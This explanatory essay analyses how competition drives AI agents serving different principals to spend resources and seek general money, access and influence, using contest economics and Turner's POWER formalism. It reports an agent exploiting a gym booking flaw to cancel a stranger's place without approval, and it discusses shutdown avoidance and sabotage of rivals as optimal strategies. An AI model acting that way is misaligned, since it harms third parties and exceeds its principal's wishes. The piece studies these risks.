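# Resource contests among AI agents that serve different principals

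## AI agents that compete for different principals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to carry out a task for someone. To book a restaurant table, for example, it opens websites, fills in forms, sends messages and, if it has permission, pays. In 2026 millions of people installed agents for everyday errands, and firms used their own agents to handle customers' questions and office tasks. Often only one person can have what an agent is trying to get, such as a particular table, the last seat on a train or the better side of a deal. Economists have long studied this kind of rivalry among people and firms, but a person who uses an agent no longer chooses each step towards the prize. This raises the question of whether competition drives each agent to gather more money, access and influence than the person or firm behind it would have chosen.

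### The gym waiting list

In April 2026 a man in Melbourne asked his AI agent to book him into a gym's popular pilates classes, which he considered a chore. The Australian broadcaster ABC first reported the case on 10 August. According to the BBC article *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026), the man runs an AI document company. He was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets people direct an agent through WhatsApp, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had already trusted the agent with his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

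The agent soon found a way to book classes months ahead, well past the gym's limit. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving up. The booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it. The agent tried cancelling the place of the first person on the list, and it worked, moving the man up to third. He told the agent to put the other person back, but it could not. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent's reply contained an apology and a promise to leave other people's places alone. The man then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

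Accounts differ on what the user had asked for. In Tidy's account, he wonders whether the agent could move him up. In The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, he asks whether it could put him at the top of the list, and in the Tom's Hardware version he asks whether there was a way to bump him up. In all three, he asks only what is possible and doesn't ask the agent to remove anyone. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* leaves the question out, which makes the agent look more wayward than it was. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, wrote in a notice the day after the ABC report that the user had not explicitly approved the removal (ASD, 2026). He says he never meant to cancel anyone's place. The story rests largely on his word, and he has since deleted the blog post in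 which he told it.

The case is weak evidence about competition among agents, because nothing suggests that anyone else on the list had an agent or did anything except wait. It does show an agent finding a method its user had not thought of, in a setting where he could move up only if someone else dropped out.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The Melbourne agent was an enthusiast's set-up. By the autumn, large companies were offering similar agents to the public. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists tasks such as booking travel, chasing refunds, lowering bills, negotiating on the user's behalf and selling a car for more. OpenAI announced its "dots" three weeks later. These agents run all day, reserve restaurant tables, handle invoices and connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian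 Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In October, Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small-business owners. It can make purchases, but Anthropic concedes it is weaker at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. Google markets Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent".

These products limit what their agents may do. Muse asks for approval before important actions, such as sending an email or buying something. A dot without a task may do research in the background but may not send messages or change anything. Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even if its user agrees, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Such rules might not have stopped the gym agent. Cancelling a reservation is neither an email nor a purchase, so a rule like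 Muse's would have required approval only if the software classed the cancellation as important.

Of the four, only Muse has a decent public estimate of use. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 10.2 million American downloads within 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Seven-day retention was 30%, so regular users were far fewer. Duet was open only to subscribers who got through a waitlist. Instinct, a startup, admitted users by invitation, and the Hindustan Times reported in October that their number was growing by about 10% a day. Its agents were already looking for sold-out concert tickets, though some large firms, including Amazon, kept personal agents out.

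Corporate agents do more routine work. Presence, which OpenAI (2026) launched in July, gives a company agents that answer questions, resolve issues, take approved actions in the company's own systems and escalate cases. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team shares to prepare reports, write code and respond to messages. A personal agent seeking a refund could easily end up dealing with a company agent that has its own instructions about refunds.

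### The terms, and the claim

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, such as the man in Melbourne or a shop whose agent handles complaints. The *mandate* is what the principal has told the agent to achieve, along with any limits the principal set. "Find me a hotel in Leeds for under £100" is a mandate with one limit.

A principal's instructions to an agent leave nearly everything out. Engadget's writer wondered whether the gym user should have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list", but people don't spell out such limits when they ask for something. Instructions are therefore a poor standard for judging what an agent did. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly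 outline. Taken literally, that would cover almost every click an agent makes. A more useful test is what the principal would have chosen if asked.

A *positional good* is something whose value depends on having it ahead of others or instead of them, such as first place in a queue. A place on the waiting list for a pilates class is positional, but the class itself is not, since everyone could attend if there were enough mats. Much of what personal agents do involves no positional good. If an agent such as Muse finds a household a cheaper energy tariff that is open to everybody, the neighbours lose nothing.

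*General resources* are money, access and influence that help with many different goals. A stored credit card, full access to someone's inbox or a friendly contact at a restaurant can help an agent with many later errands, whereas an afternoon spent reloading the restaurant's booking page helps only with getting one table.

The claim under examination has three steps. First, rivalry over positional goods leads each agent to use more money, time or computing power in trying to win them. Second, these go toward general resources as well as the task at hand. Third, the result exceeds what the principal wanted.

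Competition between agents does not always lead to escalation. Rivals sometimes give up instead, and economists' formulas for contests (situations in which the losers do not get their efforts back) predict when. Agents may also escalate fiercely and keep nothing afterwards, if all they do is reload a page faster. An agent may also accumulate access in a way that fully satisfies its principal.

Convenience could also explain why agents hold money and access. About 40% of Instinct's users connect a credit card within three weeks, by the company's own figures, presumably because an agent that can pay is more convenient than one that cannot. They would do so even if no rival agent existed. So evidence that an agent has a great deal of money and access supports the claim only if the agent has more because others compete with it.

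The gym case shows a slight link to general resources. While working on a single class, the agent found a way to cancel anybody's reservation, which would also be useful for every future class. But its user had it report the flaw, so the agent gained no further advantage from it.

### Three standards for "more than the principal would have chosen"

The phrase is ambiguous, and most disagreement about the claim would come from that ambiguity. A principal's *solo choice* is what they would have the agent acquire if there were no rivals. Their *best reply* is what they would have it acquire given what the rivals are doing. The *joint choice* is what all the principals would agree to if they could make a binding agreement.

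A made-up version of the gym shows how far apart these can lie. Suppose that one place in a class comes free and goes to whoever claims it first. Four members want it, and it is worth $20 to each of them. An agent that watches the booking page all day costs $3 to run. If no agent is watching, each member has one chance in four of noticing first, which is worth $5. If every agent is watching, the chances are again one in four, but everyone is $3 poorer. The average gain to one member is then:

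| | No other agent watches | All three other agents watch |
|---|---|---|
| Member's agent does not watch | $5 | $0 |
| Member's agent watches | $17 | $2 |

In both columns, a member does better by having the agent watch, and the same is true if only one or two of the others do so. The best reply is therefore to spend $3. The solo choice and the joint choice are both to spend nothing. A member with no rivals can just take the place, and with four members, one person gets the place either way, so leaving the agents off would save them $12 in total. Each agent spends more than either choice calls for, but it does what its principal wants in the circumstances, and no one has misunderstood an instruction or broken a rule.

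In the real case, by contrast, the agent went beyond all three standards. It went beyond the solo choice because, with no rivals, there would have been no list and nobody to remove. It went beyond the joint choice because the members of a gym would hardly agree to let any of them remove another. It also went beyond the best reply, because the others were only waiting and the user, if his account is right, did not want to get a place by having a stranger removed. He tried to reverse the cancellation when he learned of it. A best reply has to account for the principal's scruples as well as his wish for a pilates class. If a less scrupulous user had welcomed the cancellation, it would have matched the best reply but still gone beyond the other two standards.

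The two cases need different remedies. ASD classifies the gym incident as specification gaming, its term for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. An agent that understood its user better would not have taken the shortcut. In the invented example, the agents already understand their users perfectly well, so an agreement or a rule from whoever runs the booking page would help instead.

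According to the Hindustan Times, Instinct won over some restaurant-booking companies by agreeing to stop its agents from reserving tables in vast numbers and then cancelling all but one. A diner who faces no competition needs to reserve only one table. When tables are scarce, holding several and deciding later can be a sensible response to what other diners do, but diners as a group would be better off if nobody did it. The agreement pushes agents towards what diners would choose jointly, although the booking companies, rather than the diners, had to be won over.

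The joint choice is a limited standard because it counts only the principals' interests. If the principals are shops whose agents set prices, the shops would probably all agree to a high price. Agents that undercut one another go beyond that joint choice by competing harder than the shops would like, and customers benefit. Spending beyond the joint choice is therefore a loss to the principals as a group but may still benefit others.

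### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, based on the agents' incentives, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible aims fail to coordinate, as when two agents in one household each order the week's groceries. Conflict occurs between agents whose aims are at odds. Collusion is coordination between rivals that benefits them at the expense of others, such as price fixing.

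Contests over positional goods belong under conflict, though they can involve less hostility than the word suggests. The four agents watching a booking page never interact directly. The gym incident fits the classification only loosely because, as far as anyone knows, it involved one agent and several people in a queue. Reducing the conflict may lead to collusion, since agents that learn to stop wasting their principals' money on beating each other may do so at a customer's expense.

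Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can underlie any of these failures, including unequal information among agents and the difficulty of securing a system of many agents. Of the seven, commitment problems matter most for the gap between best reply and joint choice. The four gym members would all gain from leaving their agents off, but a promise to do so gives little assurance when each of them could make $17 by breaking it. Selection pressures, another of the factors, could make agents less restrained than their principals would like if users keep the agents that win and drop the ones that lose.

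## How much rivals spend on a prize only one can win

In the invented gym, each member's agent either watched the booking page all day for $3 or did nothing. Usually, though, a rival can choose how much to spend. An agent looking for work for its user can send one careful application or fifty, and an agent bidding for a contract can spend a dollar or a hundred on research. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how firms lobby governments for favours, proposed a formula for such contests. The formula gives how much each rival will spend and the *dissipation*, the share of the prize's value that the rivals together spend trying to win it.

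### The Tullock contest

Suppose that *n* agents compete for a prize worth V to each of their principals. Agent *i* spends xᵢ, and the losers get nothing back. The agent's chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the result. At r = 0, spending makes no difference and the winner is random. At r = 1, the contest works like a raffle, so an agent that accounts for 30% of total spending has a 30% chance of winning. Above r = 1, a small lead in spending gives a more than proportional advantage.

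The raffle case takes only a few lines to solve. If the other agents together spend Y, an agent that spends x gains on average

V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the first term by VY/(x + Y)². The agent should go on spending until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens when VY = (x + Y)². Identical rivals all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives

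x = V(n − 1)/n²

All of them together spend V(n − 1)/n. Each wins V with a chance of one in n, which leaves an average gain of V/n². This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no rival can do better by changing only its own spending. For a prize worth $100, the figures are:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50 | $25.00 |
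| 4 | $18.75 | $75 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0.99 | $99 | $0.01 |

As the number of rivals grows, total spending rises towards the full value of the prize, but each agent spends less. No agent will spend more than its average winnings, which are only $1 with a hundred equal rivals. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón proves that individual effort falls with the number of rivals in a wide class of contests between identical competitors, not just in the raffle.

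An agent with no rivals needs to spend almost nothing. With one rival it spends $25, and each further rival lowers that figure, so more competition does not always make each agent spend more. If the agents chose jointly, they would spend nothing however many there were, as in the gym example. When a hundred agents compete, the group wastes $99, but no single principal would see a loss of more than 99 cents.

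Two rivals for the $100 prize settle at $25 each if they keep adjusting to each other's spending. An agent's best reply to a rival that spends y is to spend √(100y) − y. That is $16 against a rival spending $4, $25 against one spending $25, $16 against one spending $64, and nothing against one spending $100. The best reply falls once the rival spends more than $25, so the two don't drive each other's spending up without limit. This assumes that each agent cares only about its own principal's gain; agents selected for doing better than their rivals can end up spending more.

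### When the highest spender always wins

Unlike a raffle, some contests give the smallest spender no chance, such as when the last train seat goes to whichever request arrives first. The standard model for these contests is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid.

*Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) shows that rational rivals bid at random, because no fixed bid is stable. Suppose two agents compete for a $100 prize. If one is sure to bid $40, the other should bid a cent more. If one is sure to bid $100, the other should stay out, but then the first has no reason to bid more than a cent. In the stable outcome, every bid from zero to $100 is equally likely, and each agent spends $50 on average. With n rivals and a prize worth V, each spends V/n on average, so their average total spending equals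 the value of the prize and nobody gains on average. This total stays the same even if some rivals stay out, as long as at least two remain.

Here too, each agent spends less on average as the number of rivals grows: $10 with ten rivals and $1 with a hundred. But individual bids vary widely. By Hillman and Samet's formula, half of all bids in a ten-way contest are below 20 cents, and a few very large ones raise the average to $10. Total spending exceeds the prize in half of all contests between two rivals and in about 44% when there are very many, according to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*. A principal's agent could therefore follow a sensible strategy and still spend heavily and lose.

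Rivals can spend as much in total as the prize is worth even when the highest spender isn't certain to win. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that this happens on average in every Tullock contest with r of 2 or more, where r measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. An organiser can reduce the waste by making extra effort count for less, or, at the extreme, by holding a lottery that ignores effort. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that if rivals move one after another and can see what earlier ones spent, a small number of them is enough to bring total spending close to the value of the prize, even in a raffle. In a contest of several battles, such as a best-of-five series, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total effort stays below the value of the prize, though the upper limit rises as the series gets longer.

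Tullock doubted that rivals usually waste the whole prize. He thought the idea could "explain too much", because actual spending often seemed to fall well short of the prize's value. Hillman and Samet offer two possible reasons: people who dislike risk bid less, and a minimum bid keeps some of them out. But in laboratory contests, people often spend more than the equilibrium amount.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies of other games, reports that by May 2026 no published study had compared language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In the bargaining, cooperation and coordination games it reviewed, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. If that carried over to contests, an agent might waste less than its user would, but this is a guess based on a different kind of game.

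### Cheaper effort and cheaper entry

AI agents make many kinds of effort far cheaper, but rivals in a Tullock contest still spend the same amount. Corchón's version of the formula includes a price c for each unit of effort. In the raffle case, each rival makes V(n − 1)/(n²c) units of effort, so halving the price doubles the effort and leaves each rival's spending unchanged. The chances of winning depend only on the proportions between rivals' efforts, so if every rival sends a hundred times as many applications, everyone's chances stay the same.

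Suppose two rivals compete for a $100 prize by sending applications. At $5 per application, each sends five. If agents lower the cost to five cents, each sends 500. The rivals still spend $50 in total, but the recipient now has 1,000 applications to read instead of ten. If reading each one costs 50 cents, the recipient's cost rises from $5 to $500, five times the value of the prize. Economists usually measure dissipation by what the rivals spend, which leaves out the recipient's cost.

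*When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, competition rose sharply on Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, and on Freelancer, a marketplace for hired work. Tasks now attract so many entries that judging them has become slow and expensive. The timing fits the theory, but the two sites may also have grown for reasons other than the reduced effort of entering.

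The result that cheaper effort leaves total spending unchanged assumes that only the ratio between rivals' efforts matters. In an exam, the gap between scores matters instead, so a lead of ten marks is worth the same whether the scores are 20 and 30 or 80 and 90. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses contests in which luck adds to or subtracts from each rival's effort and a fixed share of rivals win. In its main example, where each further unit of effort costs more than the last, halving the cost of effort doubles what each rival spends. An agent that makes test preparation cheaper could therefore increase both the amount of preparation and the money spent on it.

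Cheap agents also draw in people who would not otherwise have entered. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) adds an entry cost, which can be a fee or the value of what the entrant could have done instead. People keep entering until the next one could not expect to cover that cost, so the last column of the table determines how many enter. If taking part in the $100 raffle costs an evening worth $20, two people enter. At $5, four people enter, at $1, ten do, and at one cent, a hundred do.

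When entry costs are included, total waste varies much less with the number of rivals than spending in the contest does. The two people who gave up an evening spend $50 in the contest and $40 to enter it, for a total of $90. The hundred who entered for a cent each spend a total of $100. Cornes and Hartley calculate that four observed rivals, who spend 75% of the prize in the contest, must together have spent at least 91% of it including entry costs. So cheap agents may not add much to the total waste. They replace a few people making large efforts with many rivals making small ones, all of whom the contest's organizer has to deal with.

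*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models rivals who overrate the effect of their own effort. Overconfidence always attracts more entrants, and total spending can then exceed the prize. Those already competing try harder if they are slightly overconfident but ease off if they are very overconfident, and the level at which this changes depends on how many rivals they face.

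### Unequal rivals

So far every principal has wanted the prize equally. If one values it at V₁ and the other at V₂, each still spends until another dollar brings back only a dollar. Solving the two conditions together shows that the rivals spend in proportion to their valuations, and that their total is

V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

For two rivals who both value the prize at $100, this gives total spending of $50, as before. For valuations of $100 and $25, it gives only $20, of which the keener rival spends $16 and the other $4. The keener rival wins four times out of five and gains $64 on average, while the other gains $1. The less keen rival spends less because it has little chance of winning, so the keener rival can spend less too.

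Unequal rivals spend less, but one time in five the prize goes to the principal who values it at $25 instead of the one who values it at $100. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) counts this misallocation as a cost too. It averages $15 here, which brings the total loss to $35, still less than the $50 that equal rivals waste. Letting the winner resell the prize would correct the misallocation, but it can also lead rivals to spend more, and the paper describes cases in which the extra spending outweighs the benefit.

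Corchón shows that a rival does better in the contest than with a coin toss if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other rival does. If the prize is worth $100 to one principal and $25 to the other, the first would get $50 on average from a coin toss and $64 from the contest. It would refuse the coin toss unless the other offered something in return.

With three or more rivals, some can give up. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), one of three rivals drops out if its cost of effort per dollar of prize value is greater than the other two rivals' costs combined. Suppose three principals face the same cost of effort, and two of them value the prize at $100 each. The third should spend nothing if it values the prize at less than $50.

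Each agent generally spends less as rivals arrive, but it can spend more when the newcomer's principal values the prize as much as the strongest existing competitor's does. An agent whose principal values the prize at $100 spends $16 against a single rival whose principal values it at $25. If another agent arrives whose principal also values the prize at $100, the weaker rival drops out and the two remaining agents spend $25 each.

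In large contests, inequality among competitors usually stops reducing total spending. Cornes and Hartley show that when many competitors are tied for strongest, they crowd out the rest and together waste nearly the whole prize. Spending stays low if only one competitor is far ahead. Against a huge crowd of equal rivals, an agent that gets ten times as much from each dollar as they do wins 90% of the time, and all the competitors together spend only about 19% of the prize. A powerful agent in the hands of one firm could thus reduce total spending, but that firm would win almost everything. If everyone then got the same agent, chances would be fairer, but the waste would return.

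### Keeping up with a standard

Tullock's formula requires a definite prize. Economists have also studied competition in which people spend mainly to avoid falling behind. Fred Hirsch, who introduced the idea of positional goods in the 1970s, focused on their supply. A growing economy can produce more cars, but it cannot produce more first places or houses with the best view in town. As people get richer, they therefore spend more pursuing the same few things. In Tullock's terms, the prize is worth more dollars to them, and their spending on it rises in proportion.

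Robert Frank described the *positional externality*, a cost that one person's spending imposes on others by changing the standard they have to meet. If most applicants come to an interview in an expensive suit, an ordinary suit begins to look careless, even though nobody meant to harm the others. An agent that writes a tailored letter for every job could make a plain letter look careless in the same way. Frank also described *expenditure cascades*, in which extra spending at the top raises the standard for those just below, who then spend more and raise it for the next group.

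The cascade can lead individuals to escalate in a way the raffle cannot. A raffle player facing heavy spenders can buy fewer tickets and accept worse odds, but a job seeker who falls below the accepted standard may have no chance at all, and so has a stronger reason to keep up. A standard can only raise spending on whatever people compare, so better letters no longer help anyone if employers stop reading them.

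George Akerlof's 1976 model of the rat race explains why a standard can matter even when it measures nothing useful in itself. An employer who cannot observe workers' ability may judge them by how fast they work. Able workers then work faster than they would like so that the employer doesn't mistake them for less able ones. Tullock's formula leaves out this use of effort as a signal of something the judge cannot observe.

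*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) applies the idea to scientists who use AI to polish papers for a journal. The journal accepts a fixed share of submissions, and polishing improves how a paper looks without improving the research. All authors in the model polish equally, so none gets ahead and the number of accepted papers stays the same. An author who stopped polishing while the others continued would fall behind.

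The model also includes reviewers who can let AI write their reports. Once AI-written reports become plausible enough, many reviewers stop reading carefully, so authors gain less from polishing their papers. Authors then polish less and are better off, but the journal learns less about which papers are good. Less effort by rivals therefore doesn't always mean that the contest is working better.

Polishing can be worthwhile. For a scientist writing in a second language, AI can remove a handicap unrelated to the research. Hakobyan cites research in which AI-assisted scientific writing grew by about 400% in non-English-speaking countries between 2021 and 2024, compared with 183% in English-speaking ones. Removing the handicap also makes the contest more equal, which the formula for unequal rivals implies will increase spending.

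### When effort makes the prize bigger

In all these cases effort only decides who gets the prize, but in other contests it also produces something, as when firms compete for a patent or programmers compete to build the best model on Kaggle. Corchón notes that someone concerned with general welfare would stop many purely wasteful contests, such as fights for monopoly rights, but might well subsidise research contests.

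Effort can be useful without leaving the rivals better off. Corchón lets the prize grow with total effort. Suppose every dollar the rivals spend adds 50 cents to a $100 prize. Two rivals then spend $50 each instead of $25, and the prize grows to $150. Each still gains only $25 on average, because their extra spending equals the increase in the prize. If the effort also helps outsiders, such as patients who benefit from a new drug, the contest may be worthwhile even though the rivals would prefer to call it off. If a dollar of effort added more than a dollar to the prize, an agent would want to spend it even without rivals, so heavy spending would not be evidence of a contest.

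The model also fits badly when rivals can divide what they want. Firms that need computing time can all buy some, but each firm's purchases raise the price for the others. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that buy shares, computing time or similar resources over several rounds. Part of each price rise is temporary and part is permanent. The paper uses the *price of anarchy*, which is the best total result the agents could achieve by coordinating, divided by the total when each follows its own interest. A ratio of 2 means that the agents get half of what they could have had.

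In general there is no limit to this ratio. The proof uses two traders, one buying and one selling. But there is a limit when agents may only buy and each wants to acquire a fixed amount as cheaply as possible. The ratio then grows no faster than n²T²γ², where n is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when more of each price rise is permanent. Going from two agents to ten raises this limit 25-fold, though actual losses may be far below it.

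The limit applies only to AI agents with a fixed target, so it doesn't cover an agent whose principal wants "as much as is worth having." An agent with a fixed target cannot accumulate more than its principal asked for. It can only pay too much or buy at the wrong time, and some of what it overpays goes to the sellers rather than being wasted.

Hossain and colleagues also simulated markets in which some agents followed a simple rule of spreading their purchases in line with the market's trading volume, while others traded strategically. Total welfare was often higher when some agents kept to the rule. But those agents would have gained by switching to strategic trading, which would have left the agents already trading that way worse off.

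## Why rivalry makes general money, access and influence worth having

In Tullock's raffle, two agents each spend $25 on a $100 prize, and afterwards the money is gone. A single contest therefore gives an agent no reason to build up resources unless something links it to later contests or to what rivals hold. There are five such links. One resource can help in many contests. A flexible resource stays useful when the next contest is unknown. An early win can make later wins easier. A visible reserve can deter rivals from competing. And where only rank counts, an agent benefits as much from a rival's loss as from its own gain.

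### One resource for many contests

In this invented example, two people each want tickets to the same four sold-out concerts. Each ticket is worth $100 to either of them, and the chance of getting it is proportional to effort, as in the raffle. Their agents can work on one concert at a time, for example by studying one venue's booking system, or pay for something general, such as a membership that gives priority at every venue. A dollar of task-specific effort counts double but only in one contest, while a dollar of general resources counts once in each of the m contests (here, m is four).

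Adding two units of effort to all m contests costs m dollars if the agent prepares for each one separately, and two dollars if it buys general resources. General resources are therefore the better buy when m is greater than 2. When m is 1, they cost twice as much as specific effort for the same result. With four concerts, the totals for the whole series are:

| What the agents buy | Each agent spends | Tickets won on average | Average gain | Left afterwards |
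|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy specific effort | $100 | 2 each | $100 each | Nothing |
| Both buy general resources | $100 | 2 each | $100 each | Two memberships that cost $100 each |
| One buys general, the other specific | $89 | 2.67 and 1.33 | $178 and $44 | One membership that cost $89 |

Total spending does not rise when both agents switch to general resources, just as it did not rise when effort became cheaper in the raffle. But the spending now leaves each agent with lasting resources, which it can use for errands that nobody had in mind when it bought the membership. Like watching the gym's booking page all day, buying a membership is an agent's best reply to its rival, though it is more than the agent would choose alone or the two would choose jointly.

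The number of contests, m, depends on the mandate. "Get me a ticket for Friday" means one contest, so a sensible agent acquires no general resources. "Look after my evenings out" may mean dozens, so the same agent, facing the same rivals, should finish that job with a good deal of access.

Short mandates can be costly for the people who give them. The losing side in the table's last row could be four different people, each with an agent that wants one ticket. Each would gain about $11 on average, instead of the $25 they would get against another one-off rival. They could gain more by giving their agents longer mandates, even if they would rather not have an agent that collects memberships.

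The advantage of general resources also depends on how long they last. Suppose a resource loses half its usefulness after every contest. A dollar spent on it then provides 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, so specific effort is at least as good no matter how long the mandate lasts. An agent has little reason to collect logins that soon expire or favours that restaurant staff soon forget.

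Money fits this pattern badly because a dollar spent on one ticket can't be spent on another. An agent can use access and influence repeatedly, and money matters here mainly because it can buy them.

### Not knowing which contest comes next

The case for keeping money is stronger when the agent doesn't know what its principal will want. Suppose there will be only one contest, but it could be for a concert, a train seat or a doctor's appointment, all equally likely. A dollar spent preparing for one of them is worth two units of effort if that contest occurs and nothing otherwise, so it is worth two-thirds of a unit on average. A dollar kept for whichever contest occurs is worth one unit. The threshold is again 2, because keeping the dollar is better on average when there are more than two equally likely possibilities. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*.

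Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, describes an agent that knows it will have a goal but doesn't yet know what that goal will be. A person in that position would save money, make contacts and learn things likely to matter later, because these would help whether the person became a janitor or a president.

That argument holds even without rivals. But an agent with no rivals can often save effort by waiting for instructions before it prepares. With rivals, the ticket may be gone by the time it is ready. Rivalry increases option value by removing the time to prepare, so the effect should be strongest where prizes are taken quickly and weak where they stay available for days.

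### Head starts and reserves

Sometimes winning a contest makes the next one easier. A diner who gets a table at a popular restaurant may become a regular, and regulars may hear about cancellations first. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is particularly interested in this kind of competition.

Suppose two agents compete for $100 twice, and the winner of the first contest pays half as much for each unit of effort in the second. In the second contest, the earlier winner gains $44 on average and the earlier loser gains $11. Winning the first contest is therefore worth $133 more than losing it, the $100 prize plus the $33 difference. Each agent spends $33 on the first contest instead of $25. Each then spends slightly less on the second, $22, because the two are no longer equal. Together they spend $111 over both contests, compared with $100 if winning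 the first had given no advantage. An observer who looked only at the first contest would see each agent spend more than a $100 prize could justify, because the agents are also competing for lower costs in the second.

A reserve works differently because its effect depends on rivals knowing about it. In the earlier case, one agent has a long mandate covering four concerts and meets a different one-off rival at each. If everyone chooses at the same time, that agent builds a stock of $89. If it can build the stock first and let the others see it, $200 is just enough to keep every one-off rival out. A rival's first dollar would buy two units of effort against 200, which gives about a 1% chance of winning $100, so the rival might as well keep the dollar. The agent wins all four tickets and gains $200, compared with $178 when everyone chose at once, so deterrence makes it worth holding more than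 twice the stock in this example.

If both sides have long mandates, both may build reserves, and then neither deters the other. Carlsmith describes arms races this way. Each side adds to its arsenal because the other has one, though both would prefer smaller arsenals and to spend the savings on something else. Reserves also deter only rivals who know about them, and most people would not want their agent to show their bank balance to strangers. Firms that announce their budgets or show off their computing power are more likely to deter rivals.

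### When only rank counts

In a race between two agents, slowing the other down by a second is as useful as going a second faster. Similarly, if two agents in the raffle start with equal effort, one can raise its chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds by either doubling its own effort or halving its rival's. The Melbourne agent moved its user up the waiting list only by removing the person at the top.

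An agent that gains when a rival does worse has a reason to want access it would otherwise have no use for, such as the ability to cancel other people's bookings. In markets, an agent can seek control of a rival's supplies for the same reason. But weakening a rival is fully equivalent to improving one's own position only when two agents are competing. In a contest among a hundred agents, weakening one rival helps the other 98 as much as it helps the attacker, while improving its own position helps the agent against all 99. Attacks should therefore be more tempting when there are few rivals, or when a queue shows exactly who is in front.

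### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument from option value into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and its actions affect which state comes next. A state might be "at home with a ticket" or "shut down". A reward function R gives each state a number and stands for a goal. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve many different goals from there, and they write the formal quantity in capitals:

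POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each further step into the future. V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if its goal were R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely starting in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns a total over time into something like an average per step. The formula averages the result over a chosen distribution of possible goals.

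For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With k such states to choose from, its POWER is k/(k + 1).

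Under that formula, the benefit of each additional option shrinks quickly. Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. In this simple case, keeping options open is a good reason to have some general resources but a poor reason to keep collecting them indefinitely. Head starts and deterrence are different because they depend on how much an agent has relative to its rivals, and rivals can keep acquiring more.

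Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. They define "most" by comparing two actions, where the first leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything the second leads to, with the states relabelled. For any assignment of rewards to states, the first action is optimal under at least as many of the possible shufflings of those rewards as the second is. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single state, most goals in this sense favour avoiding it.

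The result applies to optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to trained systems for future work. It is also an average over goals, so it can fail for any particular goal. If an agent's only goal is to reach the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. An agent with a one-off mandate is a milder example, since options that open up after the ticket arrives don't help the agent get it. The model also contains only one agent, so although Turner and colleagues write that "money is power", money in their model would be just as useful if nobody else wanted any.

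### POWER among rivals

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner as mentor, extended the definition to several players. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, uses a Bayesian game, in which each player has a privately known goal drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. All the players choose their actions at the same time. A *strategy profile*, written σ, states how every player would act for each goal it might have. One player's POWER is the best average reward that it could get if everyone else kept to σ:

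POWERᵢ(σ) = the average over player i's possible goals of [the highest expected reward for i, given the others' strategies in σ]

The theorem covers *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, whatever anybody does. In such a game,

POWER₁(σ) + … + POWERₙ(σ) ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, that is, a Nash equilibrium that holds for every goal a player might have.

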